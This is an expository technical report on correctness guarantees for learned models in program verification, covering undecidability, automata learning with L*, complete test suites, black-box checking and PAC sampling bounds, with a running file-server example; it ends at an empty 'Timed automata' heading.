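# Exact and approximate correctness guarantees for learned models in program verification

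## What is verified when a learned model takes the place of something unknown?

Program verification is the branch of computer science that tries to show that a program does what someone requires of it. Here, a program is anything that takes inputs and responds by fixed rules, such as a sorting routine, a web server or the software in a card reader. The requirement must be written as a specification, which states precisely which behaviours are acceptable. A verifier is a tool that takes a program and a specification and tries to show that the program always meets the specification.

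A small file server accepts three inputs: login, read and logout. It must refuse a read before a login, and after a logout it must refuse reads until the next login. A verifier that has the server's code and this rule can try to check one against the other, but often something is missing. The vendor may keep the code secret, making the server a black box that outsiders can study only by sending inputs and observing outputs. Perhaps nobody wrote the access rule down. Or the verification question may be one that no algorithm can answer for all programs.

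When something a verifier needs is unknown, researchers infer a model of it from examples or queries. The model may be an automaton, a formula, a neural network or a language model. The verifier's results are only as reliable as the evidence that the model correctly represents what it replaces. An exact guarantee rests on a proof that covers every input or execution in a stated domain. A sampled guarantee rests on random tests, which show only that errors are improbable.

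### Testing and proof

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, illustrated the limits of testing with a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Someone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the structure of the mechanism. A proof does this by covering all inputs with one argument about how the circuit or program works.

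The slogan in the title of Hillel Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* is a little too strong. As Wayne points out, a function with few enough inputs can be tested on all of them, which amounts to a proof. One can also prove that a function treats all members of a class alike and then test a single member. Wayne's more useful observation is that testing and proving fail in opposite ways. A test suite can miss a bug but does not raise false alarms, while a prover misses no violation but may flag harmless code because it cannot prove the code is safe. In Wayne's example, the prover for the Dafny programming language warned that a list might be empty at a point where it could not be. A prover only checks that a program conforms to its specification, so if the specification is wrong, the program can pass and still have bugs.

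### What no verifier can do

The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. No algorithm answers it correctly for every program and every input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the usual proof in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to build a program q that takes any program p as input and determines whether p would halt when given itself as input. If p would halt, q loops forever; if p would not, q halts. Run on itself, q would then halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this argument in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit, though Turing did prove closely related results. Stephen Kleene published the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in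 1958.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much more general result. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The server's access rule, which requires the server to refuse every read before a login, shows why. For any program a and input i, we can write a server that responds to a premature read by first running a on i and then handing over the file. This server breaks the rule exactly when a halts on i. An algorithm that could check the rule for every server program would therefore solve the halting problem.

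Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Rice added at once: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." A proof about a particular server is still possible, and few programmers write servers like the contrived one above. The theorem also doesn't apply to programs with finitely many states, because a machine can, in principle, go through the states one by one.

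Another way out is to let the verifier give up. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, define a verifier as an algorithm that always finishes and answers either "true" or "don't know". It is sound if every program it declares correct is correct:

$$V(P,a)=\text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; P \text{ has property } a.$$

A verifier is complete if it confirms every property the program has. For properties of input-output behaviour, Cousot and colleagues prove that a verifier can be both sound and complete only in trivial cases, where each property it can be asked about holds for all programs or for none. Designers who want proofs therefore keep soundness and give up completeness. A verifier that answers "don't know" to every question is still sound, so the usefulness of a sound verifier depends on how often it answers "true".

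Researchers use the word "sound" in two nearly opposite senses. According to the abstract of a talk at the SPLASH 2016 programming conference, a sound static analysis, which examines code without running it, catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis, which examines a program as it runs, warns only of real ones. Here soundness always has the meaning in the formula, that whatever the verifier declares correct is correct.

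### What the model can stand in for

A learned model can replace the program's behaviour. In *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015) describe each run of a program as a string of the branches it takes, with a 1 for every "if" and a 0 for every "else". Some strings correspond to real runs, while others describe combinations of branches that no input can produce. A constraint solver can work out which kind a single string is, but in general no algorithm can compute the full set of strings that correspond to real runs. Chen and colleagues therefore learn an automaton that approximates this set, and then check whether it accepts a string that leads to an error.

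The unknown part may instead be the requirement. An engineer who never wrote down the server's access rule can still recognise good and bad runs, and a learner can search for a short formula that separates them. Suppose each run lists the requests the server granted, and the engineer labels "login, read" and "logout, login, read" as good, and "read" and "logout, read" as bad. The formula "no read before the first login" fits all four labels. So does the stricter formula "no read without a login since the last logout", which is the rule the engineer intends. The run "login, logout, read" satisfies the first formula but violates the second, and it is not among the examples. If the learner returns the weaker formula, a verifier may correctly prove that the server obeys a rule the engineer did not intend.

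Finally, the program and specification may both be known while the proof is missing. Proofs about loops usually need an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and that each pass preserves. Dijkstra gives a small example with two variables, r and d. Each pass halves d and then, if d ≤ r, subtracts d from r. The invariant is 0 ≤ r < d. Suppose it holds before a pass. After the halving, 0 ≤ r < 2d. If d ≤ r, subtracting d from r restores the invariant. If d > r, the invariant already holds.

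Checking this invariant took a few lines, but thinking of one can be hard. Cousot and colleagues show that when there are infinitely many possible statements to choose from, finding a correct one is strictly harder than checking one. A learned model can therefore guess an invariant and leave a sound checker to confirm it, so that a bad guess wastes time but doesn't produce a false proof. Some models instead predict the verdict directly, and such a prediction on its own is not a proof, however often the model is right. For example, in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) ask language models to predict whether C programs terminate.

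### The server as an automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of symbols and then accepts or rejects it. To describe the file server this way, let a sequence count as accepted if the server, started afresh and fed that sequence, would grant a read sent next. The correct model has two states:

| State | after login | after read | after logout |
|---|---|---|---|
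| Closed (start; rejects) | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Open (accepts) | Open | Open | Closed |

Someone who cannot see the code can recover this model by experiment. A membership query checks whether a given sequence belongs to the behaviour under study. To answer it, the tester restarts the server, sends the sequence, and then sends one extra read as a probe. The empty sequence is rejected and "login" is accepted. Extending each of these with each of the three inputs gives six sequences, but "login" has already been tested, so only five more queries are needed. The seven answers fit the table.

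But the server has a fault. After the sequence logout, logout, read, logout, read, read, it is open even though nobody has logged in, so the probe gets the file. The seventh input, whatever it is, returns the server to its normal state. After every other sequence, of any length, the server is in the state the table gives. An automaton that described the faulty server exactly would need nine states. Seven would track how many inputs of the faulty sequence have occurred, from zero to six, and two would cover everything else.

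The seven queries do not reveal this, and more queries of the same kind may not either, because infinitely many automata fit any finite set of answers. The learner could find out with an equivalence query, which checks whether the hypothesis is right for every sequence. The reply is either "yes" or "no" with a counterexample, and for the two-state model the only possible counterexample is the fatal sequence. With a black box, there is usually no way to get such a reply. A tester who tried all 1,093 sequences of up to six inputs, including the empty one, would find the fault. But without knowing that six is enough, the tester would have no reason to stop at that length or any other. As Vaandrager (2017) explains in *Model Learning*, finitely many tests never make it certain that a learned model is correct, unless one can assume a limit on the number of states in the real system.

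Faults like the file server's occur in practice. Vaandrager describes how De Ruiter and Poll learned models of nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, and found new security flaws in three of them. The model of one Java implementation contained two routes to the exchange of application data, only one of which was part of the protocol. An attacker on the line could use the other to read and alter the client's data while both ends treated the connection as secure. A small learned model revealed this flaw, but the file server's fault is harder to catch because the natural small model leaves it out.

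### Two guarantees, and the meaning of ε and δ

Let w stand for a sequence of inputs and P(w) for the statement that the server obeys its access rule after w. The two guarantees are then:

$$\text{exact:}\quad \text{for all } w,\; P(w)$$

$$\text{sampled:}\quad \Pr_{w\sim D}[\text{not } P(w)] \le \varepsilon,\ \text{with confidence } 1-\delta$$

D is the test distribution, the probability distribution from which the tests are drawn. A single counterexample makes the exact statement false for the faulty server, but the sampled statement can still be true. If D picks each of the 729 sequences of six inputs with equal probability, the server errs with probability 1/729, or about 0.14 per cent. The claim that its error is at most ε is then true for ε at 1 per cent, and only a claim with ε below 1/729 would exclude the fault. If D instead picked sequences of five inputs, the same server's error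 would be exactly zero.

The error bound ε is part of a claim about the server and D, which is true or false whether or not anybody runs a test. The number δ describes the evidence for that claim. It is the chance that the sampling procedure accepts a program whose error exceeds ε. If δ is 0.05 and a thousand laboratories each apply the procedure to such a program, on average no more than about fifty will wrongly accept it. More tests can lower δ while the claimed error stays at "at most 1 per cent", and simple arithmetic gives the number of tests required for any given ε and δ. A confidence of 95 per cent describes how reliably the procedure catches programs whose error exceeds ε, not the chance that a program is free of faults.

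The same wording can describe a learned model, with P(w) now meaning that the model and the program agree on w. Chen and colleagues use this to draw conclusions about the program from a proof about the model. Suppose the model disagrees with the program on at most a share ε of draws from D, and a verifier has proved that the model never breaks the specification. Then the program can break the specification only where the two disagree, which is on at most a share ε of draws. The guarantee about the program is therefore a sampled one, even though the proof about the model is exact.

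Computer scientists call such a result probably approximately correct, or PAC. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The idea goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compared it with equivalence queries. A learner with nobody to answer an equivalence query can run a batch of random tests instead.

Chen and colleagues use δ for the confidence, but elsewhere δ usually denotes the probability of failure. This report uses the second convention from here on, so the confidence is 1−δ, and a value of δ = 0.95 in Chen and colleagues' notation becomes δ = 0.05.

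## When can a learned model be proved exactly right?

A learner that can ask both membership and equivalence queries can recover any finite automaton exactly. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, gave an algorithm for this called L*, and later, faster algorithms keep its scheme. The guarantee covers input sequences of every length, but it assumes that equivalence queries are answered correctly, which is hard to arrange for a black box.

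### Learning the file server with L*

L* stores the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs, and each column for an ending to add to it. A cell holds 1 if the server accepts the sequence followed by the ending, and 0 otherwise. At first the only column is the empty ending, so each cell shows whether the server accepts the row's sequence. Let L, R and O stand for login, read and logout.

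The upper part of the table holds the sequences that represent states, and the lower part holds every one-input extension of those sequences. At first, the upper part holds only the empty sequence, which has a 0, and the lower part holds L with a 1, and R and O with a 0 each.

The algorithm can build an automaton once the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if every lower row matches some upper row, so that each input leads to a known state. It is not closed yet, because the row for L has a 1 and no upper row does. The algorithm therefore moves L to the upper part and adds its extensions LL, LR and LO to the lower part, with values 1, 1 and 0. The table is consistent if any two upper sequences with matching rows still have matching rows after the same input is added to both. Here the two upper rows differ, so the table is consistent. Each distinct upper row becomes a state,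 which gives the same two-state model as the seven membership queries did earlier.

The algorithm now asks whether this model is right for every sequence. A teacher who knows the server answers "no" and supplies the only counterexample, OORORR. L* adds this sequence and all its beginnings to the upper part, and the table stops being consistent. For instance, OOROR and the empty sequence have the same row, but adding R gives 1 after OOROR and 0 after the empty sequence. So R becomes a new column, which tells the two apart. The same trouble then shows up one step earlier, at OORO, and so on back to the start. After five new columns the upper part looks like this:

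| Sequence | (empty ending) | R | RR | ORR | RORR | ORORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OORO | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OOROR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OORORR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All eight rows differ, so the new hypothesis has eight states. It is still wrong, because the faulty server has nine. A freshly started server can still go through the fatal sequence, while a server that has already received an R cannot. But the rows for R and the empty sequence are both all zeros in the six columns, so the hypothesis treats the two situations as one state and wrongly predicts that ROORORR opens the server. The teacher can return ROORORR as a counterexample. The algorithm then adds OORORR as a column, which reveals the ninth state,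 and the teacher answers "yes" to the next equivalence query. The finished table has 46 rows and 7 columns, so the run took at most 322 membership queries and three equivalence queries.

L* always finishes because its hypothesis never has more states than the real system, and each counterexample adds at least one new state. The hypothesis can't have more states because two sequences with different rows must lead to different states of the system, since some ending gets different answers after them. A system with n states therefore needs at most n equivalence queries. The number of membership queries is also polynomial. Vaandrager writes that for most learning algorithms it grows linearly with the number of inputs and quadratically with the number of states.

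So proposing a model is cheap, but the proof that the final model is right rests entirely on the teacher's last "yes".

### Answering the equivalence query by testing

There is no such teacher for a black box, and a finite set of tests cannot replace one without a further assumption. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, some machine behaves exactly like the model for the first N inputs and differently afterwards, and that machine passes every test. A tester can use random tests and accept a guarantee based on sampling, as Chen and colleagues do in their tool Pac-Man. An exact answer requires an assumption that rules out machines whose faults appear only after the first N inputs.

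Proofs that a learned model is exactly right usually assume a limit on the number of states. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) recalls the classical result that if two machines with n states each behave differently, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs shows it. A tester who knows that the server has at most nine states could therefore try every sequence of up to 17 inputs and be certain. But with three possible inputs at each step, there are 3^17, or about 129 million, sequences of length 17.

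In the 1970s Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a far smaller set of tests, now known as the W-method. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe each test as three pieces joined together:

$$T = A \cdot I^{\le k+1} \cdot W$$

A is a set of sequences that together reach every state of the model. The middle piece can be any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs from I, the set of possible inputs. W is a set of endings that distinguish any two states of the model. For the server's two-state model, A consists of the empty sequence and "login". W needs only the empty ending, because one state accepts and the other rejects.

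The test suite is k-complete, which means that if the black box has at most k more states than the model and passes every test, it agrees with the model on every sequence, however long.

The middle piece needs k + 1 inputs to test every transition when the model has n states and the black box has at most n + k. If the black box passes, the sequences in A lead to n different states of it, because the endings in W get different answers there. At most k other states remain, and a shortest route from the known states to one of them runs only through others, so it takes at most k inputs. One more input tries each transition out of each state, and the ending from W checks that the transition leads where the model predicts.

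The faulty server has nine states and the first hypothesis has two, so a guarantee based on counting states needs k = 7. The suite then contains 16,402 different sequences, far fewer than 129 million. A suite with k = 5 would also catch the fault, with 1,822 sequences, because it would include every sequence of up to six inputs. That would be luck, since at k = 5 the method guarantees detection only for machines with up to seven states. At k = 4, the suite does not include the sequence that exposes the fault, so the wrong model passes.

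### What the bound costs

The middle pieces account for most of the test suite's size. For each state of the model there are |I|^(k+1) of the longest ones, where |I| is the number of inputs. With 200 inputs and k = 2, that is 200^3, or 8 million, per state, and each must be combined with the endings in W. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) worked with systems of up to 200 inputs and report in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* that suites of this kind were feasible only for k up to 2. Allowing two extra states is not much, because a single additional true-or-false variable in a program can double the number of states, as Vaandrager and Melse point out.

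No method can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case. The proof uses a machine called a combination lock, which Edward Moore described in 1956. It moves one step forward for each correct input and back to the start for a wrong one, so only the full combination opens it. With p inputs and n states, there are p^(n−1) possible combinations. Peled and colleagues show that a tester who makes fewer moves than this has left at least one combination untried, and the black box may be the lock with that combination. Similarly, a fault in the file server that takes six inputs to reach could follow any of 729 sequences, so a tester who skips one of them cannot rule it out.

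Peled and colleagues call these machines pathological. They also prove that for almost all randomly generated machines, a test of polynomial length will reveal any error. Real programs are not randomly generated, however, and a deliberately planted backdoor would probably closely resemble a combination lock.

Another way to save tests is to assume more about the system. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, note that most of a learner's interactions with a system go to testing hypotheses, and that learning a complete model of a large real system often takes more than a day. They study systems in which every output after an error is also an error, as when a network connection has closed, so a test can stop at the first error. They prove that the shortened suite still catches every wrong machine that the full suite was guaranteed to catch,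 as long as that machine's errors are permanent too. The guarantee doesn't cover a system that recovers from an error into a faulty state. In their experiments, limited knowledge about which inputs cause errors sped up learning by about a factor of ten, and detailed knowledge sped it up by much more.

### Bounding depth instead of size

In 1964 Frederick Hennie, one of the first to study such tests, wrote that more work was needed before they could handle machines with appreciably more states than the design. Vaandrager and Melse address this by changing the fault domain, which is the set of machines that the tester considers possible. Instead of all machines with at most k extra states, they use all machines in which every state is at most k inputs away from a state reached by some sequence in A. These machines may have a very large number of states.

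For a model with n states and l inputs, the new domain contains machines with up to

$$n + (1 + l + \dots + l^{k-1})(nl - n + 1)$$

states. Vaandrager and Melse work this out for a learned model of the FreeBSD implementation of TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data, which has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2 the old domain stops at 57 states, while the new one includes machines with up to 9,309.

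They call a suite k-A-complete if it catches every wrong machine in the new domain, and also every machine in which two different sequences from A lead to equivalent states. Any such suite is also k-complete. They prove that the W-method and several related methods already produce k-A-complete suites, so testers who use them get the stronger guarantee without running extra tests.

Some newer methods, which use fewer tests, do not have this property. For example, the SPYH method produces five tests for a two-state model of a turnstile that lets a person through after a coin. These tests catch every wrong machine with up to three states, but Vaandrager and Melse built a five-state machine that passes all five, although the sequence coin, push, coin, push shows it to be wrong. A W-method suite with k = 1 would have caught this machine, because each of its states is at most one input away from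 the states that the model's access sequences reach.

The file server shows the limits of the new assumption. With k = 2, the new domain contains machines with up to 22 states, but it excludes the nine-state faulty server because the server's fatal state is six inputs from the start. A guarantee based on depth needs k = 6 and 5,467 sequences, while one based on counting states needs k = 7. The new domain helps a great deal when a system has many extra states close to the expected ones, but it hardly helps when a single bad state lies at the end of a long, narrow path. Vaandrager and Melse do not establish how often real faulty systems fall inside their domains for small k.

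So far, the automata have had exactly one next state for each input. Researchers have also developed learning algorithms for non-deterministic automata, which may move to any of several states, and for weighted automata, which assign a number to each sequence instead of accepting or rejecting it. These algorithms also need answers to equivalence queries. Kocsis and colleagues generalise the W-method using category theory, which describes many kinds of mathematical structure in the same terms. They derive test suites for non-deterministic automata and for automata with integer weights from one completeness theorem. Their fault domain is also based on depth, so the tester must still assume something about how far away the unknown states are.

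### Black-box checking

Often the model is only a means of finding out whether the system meets a specification. Peled and colleagues observed that it is wasteful to learn the whole model first and check it afterwards. Their procedure, black-box checking, uses the specification from the start. It assumes that the system is deterministic, that the tester knows its inputs and can reset it, and that it has at most n states. A model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite model to see whether it can violate a specification, then joins the learner in a loop:

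1. The learner builds a hypothesis from membership queries.
2. The model checker compares the hypothesis with the specification. If the hypothesis can violate it, the tester runs the offending sequence on the real system. If the system misbehaves as predicted, this is a real bug and the procedure stops. If not, the hypothesis is wrong, and the sequence goes back to the learner as a counterexample.
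3. If the hypothesis satisfies the specification, the tester runs the W-method's tests, first assuming that the system has no more states than the hypothesis and then allowing one more at a time, up to n. A failed test goes back to the learner. If all the tests pass, the procedure declares that the system meets the specification.

On the file server, the two-state hypothesis satisfies the access rule, so the model checker finds no violation and testing has to find OORORR. The learner then builds the eight-state hypothesis. The model checker immediately finds that a read after OORORR would succeed without a login, the tester confirms this on the server, and the procedure stops. It has found the bug even though its model is still wrong, because it lacks the ninth state.

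Proving that there is no bug costs much more. Let l be the number of states the system really has, in its smallest equivalent form, p the number of inputs and m the number of states in the automaton for the specification. Peled and colleagues give these bounds on the running time:

$$\text{with an error:}\quad O(l^3 p^{\,l} + l^2 mn)$$

$$\text{without an error:}\quad O(l^3 p^{\,l} + l^3 p^{\,n-l+1} + l^2 mn)$$

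For a correct system, the additional term is exponential in n − l, the gap between the assumed limit and the true size, so setting n high to be safe makes the term much larger. The choice of n matters much less when the system has an error.

If nobody can justify a value for n, the procedure can run for as long as time allows. If it finds a violation of a rule that a finite run can break, such as "no read before a login", the violation is still real. If it finds no violation, either the system is correct, or both its size and the length of its shortest counterexample exceed some limit that depends on the time spent.

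### How quickly does it find bugs?

Although the original proposal checks every hypothesis, most later users ran the model checker only once, on the final model. Pellen and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether checking during learning finds bugs sooner. They used 77 models that earlier projects had learned from real software, covering Bluetooth devices, implementations of the security protocols SSH and DTLS, and controllers from the chip-equipment maker ASML. Each model came with a list of properties, and in 310 cases a model violated one. The procedure included a monitor that compared each response with the specification as it arrived, and they repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

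Across all the seeds, black-box checking found 304 of the 310 violations, and a single run found 278 on average. The comparison with full learning covers only the 118 violations in models that could be learned completely. For those, black-box checking needed on average about 3 per cent of the queries that full learning took, and never more than 53 per cent. Small, wrong hypotheses were usually enough to find a violation, as with the file server. For one controller with 3,966 states, hypotheses with an average of 14 states exposed violations of 5 of its 17 properties.

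Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with model-based testing, which here means generating tests directly from the specification without learning a model. They chose 48 bugs that black-box checking could find with low to moderate effort, so its perfect score, all 48 in every run, was largely settled in advance. The result for model-based testing is more informative. It found only 32 of the bugs in at least one run and 17 in every run, although it had ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. The researchers left out the W-method and its relatives because early trials showed them to be ineffective with such sketchy specifications and so many inputs.

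All the experiments ran on simulations of the learned models because simulation is faster. Learning a model of one SSH server took two days with the real software and takes about 40 seconds in simulation. However, the protocol benchmarks therefore include only bugs that an earlier learner had already captured in a model. If one of those servers had a fault like the file server's and the earlier project missed it, the benchmark would be missing it too. This is less of a risk for the ASML controllers, because their code came from known state machines and the learned models could be proved correct.

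Black-box checking also saves little when there are no bugs to find. Among the fully learned systems that satisfied at least one of their properties, it used on average 92 per cent of the queries that full learning needed to finish, and in one case 117 per cent. These figures leave out the most demanding step, which is the testing that continues after the hypothesis is already correct. The experiments stopped as soon as the hypothesis matched the system, which the researchers could check because they had the true model. Someone testing a real black box would not know that the hypothesis was correct and would have to keep testing. Because the assumptions needed to be certain that a learned model is correct are typically unrealistic, Pellen and colleagues suggest that the main goal should be to find bugs as quickly as possible.

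## How does random sampling replace the proof, and how many samples does it take?

When random tests replace an equivalence query, the learner takes the answer to be "yes" if the model and the program agree on every test. The number of tests depends on how much error and how much risk of a wrong "yes" the tester will tolerate, not on how many states the program has. Random testing therefore avoids the W-method's exponential growth in tests, but it loses the W-method's protection against faults that random tests rarely trigger.

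### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model disagrees with the program on more than a share ε of draws from the test distribution D. A single random test misses the disagreement with probability below 1 − ε, and r independent tests all miss it with probability below (1 − ε)^r. Because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε),

$$(1-\varepsilon)^r \le e^{-\varepsilon r} \le \delta \quad\text{whenever}\quad r \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

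If a tester runs that many tests and accepts the model only if all of them pass, the probability of accepting a model with error above ε is at most δ. The same argument works without a model if we replace "disagrees with the program" with "breaks the specification".

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires 300 tests. This number rises much faster with accuracy than with confidence. Halving ε doubles it, while lowering δ from 5 per cent to one in a million raises it only to 1,382.

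If D again picks each of the 729 sequences of six inputs with equal probability, 300 tests find the file server's fault only about a third of the time. The guarantee still holds, since the server's error is below 1 per cent. Finding the fault with 95 per cent probability takes about 2,183 tests. Trying each sequence once would find it for certain in a third as many tests, because random tests repeat sequences. So sampling is worthwhile only when the tester can accept an error rate well above that of a single sequence.

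A fault that only one particular sequence of twenty inputs triggers is impractical to find either way. There are about 3.5 billion such sequences, so finding the fault with 95 per cent probability takes about 10 billion random tests, or four months at a thousand tests a second.

### Testing one hypothesis after another

L*'s first hypothesis is rarely correct, and each wrong hypothesis could pass its batch of tests by luck. If the chance of that were 10 per cent in each round, the learner would have an 88 per cent chance of accepting one of 20 successive wrong hypotheses.

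In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin avoids this by giving the first round half of the total allowance δ, the next round a quarter, and so on. The i-th hypothesis then has to pass

$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

tests. A hypothesis with error above ε passes that many with probability at most δ/2^i, and δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … never exceeds δ, however many rounds the learner needs. With ε = δ = 0.1, the first hypothesis faces 30 tests and the twentieth 162. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first faces 5,299.

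The halving is convenient but not essential. Someone who knew in advance that there would be at most 20 rounds could split δ equally among them, and 53 tests per round would be enough for ε = δ = 0.1. But for a black box, the number of rounds is usually unknown in advance.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the rule requires 3,689 tests of the server's two-state model, and the probability that they include the fatal sequence OORORR is 99.4 per cent. L* then builds the eight-state model from the previous section, and the second round runs 4,383 tests. All of them are certain to pass, because D contains only sequences of six inputs and the shortest sequence on which the eight-state model is wrong has seven. The learner therefore returns a model that has zero error under D but is wrong about infinitely many sequences.

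### What the arithmetic assumes

Multiplying 1 − ε by itself r times is valid only if the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. If a tester forgets to restart the server between sequences, the draws are not independent, because each test begins where the last one left off. Many bug-hunting tools steer towards code they have not yet reached, which violates both conditions. Such a tool may well find more bugs, but the formula no longer gives its chance of missing one. For this reason, Chen and colleagues restart their test generator after every batch and count each batch as one draw. If the distribution changes after testing, the guarantee does not apply to the new one.

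The tester must also recognize when a test has failed. Suppose the probe read times out on an open server half the time, and the tester records each timeout as a refusal. Each test then exposes a disagreement with probability ε/2 instead of ε, so the tester needs twice as many tests.

Finally, each round needs fresh tests, because L* builds each new hypothesis to fit the old counterexamples, and passing those again is no evidence that the hypothesis is correct. Testing many hypotheses on one set of samples requires a different bound.

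### Few samples, hard search

Let H be a finite set of candidate models. Any particular bad candidate fits m random samples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, so the probability that some bad candidate fits them all is below |H|(1 − ε)^m. This is at most δ when

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The logarithm keeps the number of samples small. An automaton with nine states and three inputs has 27 transitions, each with nine possible targets, and each state either accepts or rejects, so there are about 3 × 10^28 such automata. Yet 6,856 labelled random sequences are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With 95 per cent confidence, every nine-state automaton that fits all of them has an error of at most 1 per cent.

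Angluin uses a simpler set of candidates to show what the learner gives up for this saving. The learner must identify a secret string of n bits. As with the combination lock, a learner with membership and equivalence queries may have to try nearly every candidate, which for 20 bits means over a million queries. By the finite-class bound, 1,686 random samples are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The learner returns the secret string if it appears in the sample, and otherwise any string that does not. When all strings are equally likely to be sampled, it nearly always returns a wrong one. The wrong string still counts as approximately correct because it misclassifies only about two strings in a million.

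The bound also leaves open how to find a candidate that fits. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a sample is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) gives a slightly modified version of a proof by Zhang that shows where the difficulty comes from. The proof starts with the problem of colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour.

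Every point and every link gets its own input symbol. In the sample, one end point of each link followed by that link is accepted, and the other end point followed by the same link is rejected, so the two end points must lead to different states. Points with no link between them may share a state. An automaton with K + 1 states fits the sample exactly when K colours are enough, so a fast way to find the smallest automaton would also solve the colouring problem quickly.

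Finding an automaton close to the smallest size is also hard. Pitt and Warmuth prove in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* that if the smallest consistent automaton has s states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding one with fewer than s^k states, for any fixed k, unless P = NP. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014) strengthened this result in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, showing that the best possible guarantee is scarcely better than a tree that memorises the whole sample, which predicts nothing about other inputs. Dumitru and colleagues prove that finding the smallest automaton remains hard even when the sample is one long run over two input symbols, with the machine's response recorded after each step, as in an engineer's log of a machine that can't be reset.

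None of this quite shows that automata are hard to PAC-learn. Pitt and Warmuth point out that a fast way to find a fairly small consistent automaton would be enough for PAC learning but may not be necessary. Their result implies only that a fast learner would have to return very large models. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant closed most of this gap by showing that automata are not efficiently PAC-learnable from random examples if certain cryptographic problems, such as factoring a particular kind of large integer, are intractable.

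In the colouring proof, the learner has to guess which points can share a state because the sample leaves out most combinations of points and links. Membership queries remove this obstacle by letting the learner run the machine on the missing combinations. Pitt and Warmuth recount two older results that show the same contrast. If the sample contains every string up to a given length, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest automaton, but if even a small fraction of those strings is missing, the problem is NP-hard.

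L* runs the program on chosen inputs to get the data it is missing, and random tests supply the counterexamples. Together they PAC-learn any finite automaton in polynomial time. This works when the learner can run the program on any input it chooses, but learning from old logs alone is still hard.

### Recurrent neural networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. It can behave in ways that no finite automaton reproduces, so exact learning may never finish. The sampling argument still applies, because it doesn't depend on how the network works internally.

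Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use L* to learn only the set of sequences that the network accepts and the specification forbids. To answer a membership query, they run the network on the sequence and check the result against the specification. If the learned automaton accepts nothing and passes its tests, violations have a probability of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. If it accepts something, the network certainly breaks the specification, because an accepting state appears only after some real sequence has broken it. The procedure stops early if the automaton or the queries grow too large. (Mayr and colleagues give a formula with more tests per round than Angluin's, but counts in their results such as 669 and 66,847 match hers.)

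Learning the violations directly avoids many false alarms. Mayr and colleagues checked a network trained on the behaviour of a cruise controller against the rule that no braking event may come before the driver has accelerated. The direct method found no violation in any run, and its largest batches, of 66,847 tests, took about half a second. They also tried learning a model of the whole network and checking that instead. Seven attempts finished, all with models over the size limit, and five of those models broke the rule. When they ran two million random sequences, they could not confirm any of those violations on the network itself.

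A network that labelled the logs of a distributed file system as normal or abnormal gave a more worrying result. It had missed no abnormal log in a balanced test set of 33,600. Yet every run of the checker found sequences that the network called normal although they contained symbols seen only in abnormal logs, and finding the first took a few seconds on average. The test result applies to logs like those in the test set, and some of the sequences the checker generated may never occur in a real system.

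### Timed automata

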